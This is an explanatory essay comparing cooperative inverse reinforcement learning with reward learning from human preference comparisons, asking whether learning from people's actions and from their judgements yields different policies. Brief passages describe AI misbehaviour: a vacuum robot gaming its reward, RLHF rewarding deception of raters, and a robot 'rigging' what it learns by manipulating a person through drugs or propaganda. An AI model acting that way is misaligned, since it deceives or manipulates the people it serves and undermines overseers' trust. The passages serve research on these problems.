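# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human preferences: do they recover different policies from the same person?

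## What does each method learn from, and what does it produce?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference-based reward modelling are two ways of teaching a machine what a person wants when nobody can write it down as a formula. In IRL, the person does the task, and an algorithm infers which goals would explain their behaviour. In preference-based reward modelling, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, usually the machine's own. Both methods produce a numerical score for behaviour, which engineers then train a machine to maximise.

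People do not always act in the way they judge best, though. A driver may speed every morning and still pick the calmer drive when comparing two recordings. A machine that learned from this person's driving might then drive differently from one that learned from their comparisons. Whether it would depends on how each method turns this evidence into a score.

### Driving home as an example

Suppose someone drives home from work every day. The car's state at any moment is, for simplicity, the stretch of road it is on. At each junction the driver takes an action: left, right or straight on. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole drive. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A reward function gives each state or action a number that represents how good it is to the person. For this driver, it might be −1 for every minute on the road and a further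 −0.5 for every left turn across traffic.

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that finds a good policy for a given reward function, mostly by trial and error. In their survey, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the largest J.

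The policy depends on R, which is easy to get wrong when written by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Both methods instead infer R from a person.

### Learning from what a person does

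IRL learns from demonstrations, which are trajectories the person produces by acting. To infer a reward function from them, the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces actions. The simplest human model is that people act perfectly. This model fails when a driver misses a turn, because no sensible reward function makes missing the turn the best choice.

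Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a more forgiving model, in which better trajectories are likelier and worse ones remain possible:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose three routes home have total rewards of −10, −11 and −12. With β = 1, the driver takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β = 0, the driver picks at random, and with β = 5, the driver takes the best route more than 99% of the time. Researchers call a person who fits this formula Boltzmann-rational. Ziebart and colleagues left β out, which amounts to folding it into the reward, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling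 every reward.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 states. The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They described each trip by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. A trip's reward was a weighted sum of these counts, so learning the reward function meant finding 22 weights.

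The fitting step picks the weights under which the recorded trips are most probable. The algorithm starts with some set of weights and calculates how many motorway miles and hard left turns a Boltzmann-rational driver with those weights would produce. It compares these numbers with what the taxi drivers did and adjusts the weights, repeating the process until the numbers match. The team could then express the weights in seconds. For instance, the drivers chose routes as if each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds beyond the actual driving time.

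The last step is to turn the reward function into a policy. For routes, a planner can find the path with the highest total reward; for harder tasks, reinforcement learning can find the policy. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward function to all 25 drivers, so it doesn't describe any single driver. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The drivers evidently cared about something besides time. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that the same approach improved route quality by 16 to 24% at global scale.

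IRL is ambiguous because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues could accept this ambiguity because, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the counts, a learner that matches the counts does exactly as well as the drivers, whatever their true weights are. But such a learner also matches the habits that a driver would rather not have. The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer, but not for a driver who takes the same bad turn every day out of habit. The fitting step will interpret that habit as a preference for the turn.

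The choice of human model matters even without bad habits. A common alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to single actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Ziebart and colleagues compare the whole-trajectory and action versions of the formula on three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The trajectory version gives each route a third of the trips, while the action version gives half to the route that starts on its own road and a quarter to each of the others. A learner would therefore draw different conclusions from the same driver depending on which version it used, even before accounting for bias.

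Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which the human and robot share one reward function, the human's, and only the human knows it at the start. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot observe a person and then adopt the reward function it infers. First, a robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring coffee to the person. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches poorly because they don't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is. CIRL reduces to classical IRL when the human acts as though the robot did not exist.

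### Learning from what a person judges

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, was motivated by tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as a backflip with the body of a one-legged robot. Its system runs three processes at the same time. A policy acts and produces trajectories, a person compares pairs of clips from those trajectories, and a neural network learns to predict the person's choices. The policy trains on the rewards that the network predicts. In the driving example, the software would drive badly at first and improve as the person repeatedly chose the better of two clips.

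The clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. To connect choices with rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with players in place of clips. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

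loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 beats clip 2) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 beats clip 1) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

This is the same Boltzmann formula with only two options. If two clips have total rewards of −10 and −11, the formula gives the judge a 73% chance of picking the better one, with β folded into the reward as before. The judge chooses between two clips that somebody else selected, whereas a demonstrator chooses from everything they could have done, so the denominator of the IRL formula has to sum over all of those options.

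Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model of the human rater to include a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They used no discounting, so the model assumes that the rater doesn't care when in a clip something happens. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change how two clips of equal length compare.

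The results were good for 2017. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, and on one of them, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Raters needed three to five seconds per comparison. The backflip took 900 comparisons, which members of the team judged in less than an hour.

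Judging a task and doing it can convey different information. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty on large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Someone doing a task feels the effort, so demonstrations can reflect effort that is missing from comparisons of video clips. The raters' judgements also had a slant in the racing game Enduro, where they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The agent learned more from this than from the game's own score, at least with a comparable learning algorithm.

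The comparisons also depend on the agent. When the team collected all of them at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on endlessly. The network had not been trained on comparisons of the kind of play the agent later developed. Demonstrations, at least in classical IRL, do not depend on the learner in this way. Two agents could therefore behave differently because one method had evidence about situations that the other lacked. A fair test of the effect of human bias has to rule out this explanation.

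The method is now best known from language models, where people compare two answers to the same question. The whole procedure, from judgements to reward model to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes pairwise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry reward as still the typical recipe. Yu and colleagues list several alternatives to this recipe's model of human judgement, including a 2022 proposal that people judge a clip by how far each decision fell short of the best one available, not by the reward collected along the way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) disputes the assumption that one fixed β can describe all human error, arguing that real errors are often systematic and depend on context.

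### Revealed and stated preferences

In ordinary use, a preference is a comparative evaluation in someone's mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it the same way. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. Economists kept much of his method but largely ignored his definition.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. It also discusses stated preferences, as "self-reported preferences". These are what people say when asked, and they can differ greatly from what people do. About 70% of American smokers reported that they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried in the previous year, stopping for at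 least a day, but failed. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said that they saved too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

Beshears and colleagues use a small calculation to show how one person can hold both positions. An investment lowers wellbeing by 4 units when it is made and raises it by 6 one period later. The person counts anything in the future at half its value, a pattern called present bias. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to make it. On the day, the loss is immediate, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. A learner that sees only the actions, and has no model of present bias, will conclude that the loss outweighs the gain, while one that asks in advance will conclude the opposite.

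Beshears and colleagues do not conclude that the statement is the truth and the action the mistake, because saying something commits a person to little and people sometimes say things to make an impression. But people also act to make an impression, and their actions respond to things that have little to do with their goals. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, the figure was between 86% and 96%.

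Machine learning researchers use the labels "stated" and "revealed" inconsistently. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI agent. They call the choices revealed preferences and the instructions stated ones. An agent given the choices predicted 74% of each person's later decisions on average, and an agent given the instructions predicted 71%. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and then rated answers from language models. They call the survey replies stated preferences and the ratings revealed ones. Yet rating an answer is very close to what Christiano's raters did, which other writers count as stating a preference. It is safer to distinguish between actions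 and judgements, and to check which of the two each experiment used.

### Where the question comes from

One of those other writers, Sammy Martin, set out the question in an August 2020 comment on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Martin was replying to Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* (2020), which starts from an earlier theoretical result that behaviour alone cannot separate what people prefer from what they believe and how they are biased. The driver who speeds every morning may love speed, or may hate it and lack self-control, and the recordings look the same either way. A learner needs assumptions beyond the behaviour itself to tell these apart.

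Martin's answer was that a person's approval is a second source of information. In Martin's view, the same preferences underlie acting and approving, but people choose actions through one process and choose what to approve of through another, and the two processes produce different errors. Martin's example was that people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they want. CIRL learns from behaviour, so it should extract revealed preferences, while learning from human preferences should extract stated ones. Martin hoped eventually to combine the two sources, but first proposed checking that "the methods actually do end up with different policies".

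Christiano and colleagues had already described their system as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. The contrast Martin had in mind is therefore easier to see between classical IRL and preference-based reward modelling.

The suggestion also combines three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: actions and judgements are biased in different ways, the reward functions learned from them differ, and the resulting policies differ.

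The easiest claim to believe is that people's actions and judgements carry different biases, and the evidence from smokers and savers partly supports it. But answering a survey about giving up smoking is very different from choosing between two clips that last a second or two. Clips that short leave out most of the consequences, so people comparing them may have biases that appear neither in surveys nor in behaviour.

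These biases can make the learned reward functions differ only if the human models don't account for them. A learner that knew how strongly a person discounts the future could correct for it, and might learn the same reward function from the person's actions as from their judgements. The standard formulas allow only for random error. When a person errs systematically, the human model is misspecified, meaning it doesn't match the person, and the bias can end up in the reward function. Even so, different reward functions are weak evidence of different biases, because small samples or different situations can also produce them.

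Different reward functions may produce the same policy. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which route is best. Suppose the demonstrations imply that the driver would accept 5 extra seconds of driving to avoid a left turn, and the comparisons imply 10. If a route with one more left turn saves a minute, both cars take it. They choose different routes only when the extra turn saves between 5 and 10 seconds, and how often that happens depends on the street map as much as on the driver.

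## Does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning learn only from what people do?

CIRL can learn from a person's judgements as well as their ordinary behaviour. In a CIRL game, the person knows that the robot is learning, and their actions can include anything the designer allows, such as pressing a button to choose the better of two clips. Even ordinary actions mean something different when the person is trying to teach. Sammy Martin's suggestion assumed that CIRL learns from behaviour and therefore extracts revealed preferences, but that describes a robot watching someone who ignores it.

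### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ represents what the person wants, such as how much a driver dislikes left turns, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the resulting reward for taking actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

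At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from P₀. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players choose an action, see what the other chose and earn the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the largest

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The robot does not observe the rewards it earns, so it has to work out θ from what the human does.

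Finding the best policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker in which part of the state is hidden. The decision-maker is a coordinator who does not know θ. The coordinator gives the human a rule assigning an action to each possible θ, gives the robot an action, and observes what the human does. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible θs.

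Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it gives to each θ. An afternoon of driving and an answer to a question both matter to the robot only through their effect on this belief.

With 5 possible actions and 10 possible θs, for example, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰ rules to choose from, or nearly 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything. Their method also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's behaviour as teaching.

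### Acting alone and acting to teach

If the robot uses classical IRL, a person who knows this can sometimes do better by acting differently than they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a game. The person moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

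Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot running IRL then infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

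Making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). If the person chooses this way, the robot would gain nothing by responding differently, so the arrangement is stable.

The person's choice of one of each reveals a preference about everything the person and the robot will make between them. An observer who treated this choice as an ordinary revealed preference would instead conclude that the person values staples and paperclips equally.

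The team also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random place and steered itself. The reward on each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the robot inferred the weights with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. One version of the human was an expert who collected as much reward as possible. The other was a teacher who chose the trajectory τ with the highest value of

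φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature counts along the trajectory, and φ_θ is the counts the robot expects from somebody with reward parameter θ. The first term is the reward the trajectory collects, and the second penalises trajectories whose counts differ from φ_θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to communicate. On a map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the teacher visited both.

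Over 500 random sets of weights, the robot learned more from the teacher on every measure. Its regret was lower, and both its inferred weights and the behaviour they implied were closer to the true ones (F > 962, p < .0001 for each). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics don't give their size. The simulated teacher also had an exact model of how the robot learned, which few people would have.

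How much a teacher could convey depended on the rationality coefficient β that the robot assumed, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. With β at zero, the robot treats all behaviour as random and learns nothing. With β very high, it expects perfect behaviour, and the teacher can't signal which reward function is right because many share the same best trajectory.

A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone acting alone can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Only the person knows which shape to build. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs its next block at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

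A person who wants the low shape puts a block at the side. A robot running IRL calculates that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time, so it raises the probability of the low shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, and the robot puts a block on top and completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that prevents this, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

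A robot that expects the person to teach infers the right shape. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top, since that removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that for a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and is optimal for the whole game. In this example, two robots build different shapes after the same move because they model the person differently, so a difference in recovered policies doesn't have to come from bias in the person.

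### Answering a question is also a move

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe learning from demonstrations as a CIRL game with two phases, in which the human demonstrates and the robot then acts. Comparisons fit the same structure. In the first phase, the robot shows a driver two clips, and the driver's only actions are to choose one or the other. In the second phase, the robot drives, and θ determines how much reward both get.

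People can teach through comparisons as well as demonstrations. Suppose the robot in the office supplies game asks whether the person would rather have two staples or two paperclips, allows "equal" as an answer, and takes the answer literally. If θ is 0.49, the truthful answer is staples, and the robot makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person answers "equal" instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better by misstating their preference, for the same reason they did better by making one of each.

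The difference between acting and judging is therefore separate from the difference between acting alone and teaching. A study that compares someone's everyday driving with their answers to an experimenter changes both at once, because the driver isn't teaching anybody. If the reward functions learned from the driving and the answers differ, the cause might be that people judge differently from how they act, or that they behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them.

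CIRL is a problem statement that specifies what each player knows and what counts as success, but not how to find good policies. RLHF is a training procedure, so it also isn't quite right to treat the two as rival methods. An engineer could use RLHF as a rough way of solving a CIRL game in which people can only answer questions.

The two lead to different designs in practice. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues note in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* that most systems learn a reward function and optimise for it in separate stages. A robot that solves an assistance game does both together, so it can proceed with the parts of a task it is sure about and ask a question when the answer would change what it does. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance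 over Reward Learning* (2020) that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also argues that RLHF discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because it trains for highly rated single replies, and that it rewards deception when raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the true reward rather than the rating, which in principle removes the incentive to deceive. But outside a simulation, the assistant has to infer the true reward from what people do and say, so a poor model of human behavior can bring that incentive back.

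These games remain difficult to solve even in theory. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for assistance games repeated over many rounds. In each round, the person wants something and acts, and the assistant responds having seen only the action, so the action has to both earn reward and inform the assistant. The algorithms come to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, so it applies more to two well-designed programs than to a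 person with habits and biases.

### When the robot is wrong about the person

A robot's assumption that a person is teaching it can backfire if the person isn't. Milli and Dragan call people literal if they simply pursue reward, and pedagogic if they choose actions that inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden,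 which is wrong if grass is allowed and a literal person happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the players share a payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U their joint payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because a pedagogic person acts to inform that robot. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help either. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and it is usually worse.

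They tested this on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and they earned the learner's points as well. They were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

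The robots had to infer which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, though the theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do clearly better.

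Part of the explanation is that people who mean to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop alone would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

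A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either did alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that has two possible goals and three behaviours, here called A, B and C. Only goal 1 produces A and only goal 2 produces C, but either goal can produce B. In their data goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1, but the learner starts by treating them as equally likely. If its model gets the frequency of every behaviour exactly right, the learner gives the two goals equal chances when it sees B. If the model exaggerates how often goal 2 leads to B, it predicts behaviour less well, but the learner correctly gives goal 2 a two-thirds chance when it sees B. Engineers therefore can't assume that a human model that predicts people better will also improve the inferred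 rewards.

Lazarski and Fisac respond to such doubts by arguing that a robot that expects teaching is easier to steer, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. In their block game, a person can get either shape from that robot. The problem that Milli and Dragan identified remains, because a literal person who wants the tall shape will put a block at the side half the time and get the low one. Which robot is better depends on how many users will learn to steer the one that expects teaching.

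CIRL also assumes that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption and simulates people who are still finding out which of several options they like. In these simulations, assistance helped all four kinds of imperfect learner when the robot had a correct model of how they learned. A robot that modeled them as choosing well apart from random errors could leave them worse off than having no robot.

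Stuart Armstrong's post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* concerns a robot that can change what the person wants. Suppose the robot's first move could be to manipulate the person, for example by drugging them or exposing them to effective propaganda. The person would then pursue a different reward function than they would have otherwise. The robot might treat the manipulated behaviour as irrational, but it can't determine from behaviour alone which reward function is the real one. Or it might conclude that the person had a compound preference all along, for one thing after manipulation and another otherwise. The robot would then formally be learning about a fixed θ, but in practice it would be choosing the person's reward function, and it would choose whichever one it expected to satisfy more easily.

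The "bias" in Armstrong's title is this influence of the robot over what it learns, not human error. Later writing, such as *Rigged reward learning*, calls this "rigging". One reader objected that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state and the state doesn't include changes inside the person's head. If so, the theorems about optimal policies don't cover robots that can change people's minds.

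### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in the video game Minecraft. The human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks. Each change earns a point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses a point if it takes it further away. The blueprints came from houses that people had designed in an earlier study, and the team held some back for testing.

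The team first fixed the human's policy, using a program that imitated recorded players. The assistant's task is then a POMDP, as Shah and colleagues had shown. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at it. Because the assistant didn't know the goal, it placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to place almost none. The best of several tuned versions built only 7% of the house.

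AssistanceZero, the team's own algorithm, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. A neural network takes the history of the game and estimates which block belongs at each position, what the human will do next, which moves look promising and how much reward lies ahead. A search procedure then tries sequences of moves. At each step it picks a move for the assistant, draws a move for the human from the network's prediction, and scores the result by averaging over the houses the human might want. The network trains on these games, with the true blueprints as answers. With the same simulated human as before, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158.

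An assistant that works with one simulated human may fail with real ones, so the team compared eight human models. Two chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these approximated a Boltzmann-rational person. Three imitated five people recorded over 18 building sessions, in half of which an experienced player helped. The other three combined imitation with planning. After three minutes, real players had finished 25% of a house, compared with 79% for the Boltzmann-like model, 9% for an imitator trained on all the recordings, and 26% for a model that combined that imitator with planning.

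The team then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The two reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, and the models that combined imitation with planning produced the best. The usual IRL assumption that people maximise reward was therefore a poor basis for an assistant here. Bias may not be the reason, since real players are also slower and less skilled than a program that plays to win.

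For comparison, the team trained two assistants in ways that resemble the training of language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a simulated human's moves from 10,000 games without seeing the blueprints, and acted when it was confident about the human's next move. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. The team tried 540 combinations of settings to improve the fine-tuned assistant's performance. All three assistants then worked with the same simulated human, which used imitation and planning.

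| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 on average on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

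Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. Breaking that block was both part of the building work and a judgement of what the assistant had done, so revealed and stated preferences are hard to distinguish in a game like this one.

The assistants learned different policies, but the experiment did not isolate human bias as a cause. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, whereas AssistanceZero had a planner, a reward rule supplied by the researchers, and many simulated games with known blueprints. None of the assistants learned from comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF because its usual form has people compare single responses, and in Minecraft it is hard to say whether one step to the left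 is better than one step up. To test the effect of bias, researchers would need to keep the algorithm and the houses the same, then train one assistant on how people build and another on how the same people judge buildings.

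## Would the two methods agree about a person without biases?

Even that experiment could mislead, because the assistants might still differ if the builders had no biases. A gap between two policies is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the gap an unbiased person would produce. Suppose a person's actions and judgements both follow from one reward function, their errors are random, and the learner's model of the person is correct. With unlimited data, the two methods will then usually recover the same best policy for the environment the data came from. They can still recover different policies once the environment changes, and with realistic amounts of data they often do.

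### The same choice from different options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of evidence under one version of the Boltzmann formula. If the person's reward function is R and the set of options is C, they pick option c with probability

P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C: the two clips in a comparison, or every possible trajectory in a demonstration.

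The grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory, so that the option has a reward. Clips and demonstrations are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. The function matters for less direct evidence, such as a person's choice between switching a robot off and doing nothing. Here ψ maps switching it off to a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is, and doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to follow.

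To learn from a choice, the learner gives each candidate reward function a starting probability, multiplies it by P(c | R), and rescales the results so they add up to one. Evidence from actions and judgements can go into the same calculation, because R is the same throughout.

The example of the driver with three routes home, worth −10, −11 and −12, shows why the two channels should agree. With β = 1, the driver takes the best route about 2.7 times as often as the second best, and picks it about 2.7 times as often when comparing recordings of the two. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, so the learner finds from either channel that the best route is worth 1 more than the second best.

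A single demonstration can convey more information than a single comparison. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, whereas a driver who picks one of 1,024 routes can convey up to ten. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If the person compares two clips that both end at the goal, and only one crosses the rug, the learner finds out about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration also rules out reward functions that make the goal bad, since the person could have gone somewhere else.

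The learner can see the options in a comparison, but has to guess them in a demonstration. Suppose a driver's van is too tall for a tunnel, and the learner doesn't know this. It will infer from the route taken that the driver dislikes the tunnel. It won't make this mistake if it asks the driver to compare recordings of both routes.

### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner still can't know after unlimited data. They group together all the reward functions that would lead a person to produce the same data. No learner can tell the functions in a group apart, but this is harmless if they all have the same best policy. In their analysis, the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state s and the action a.

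If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, two ambiguities remain for the states the demonstrator can reach. One is potential shaping, which replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

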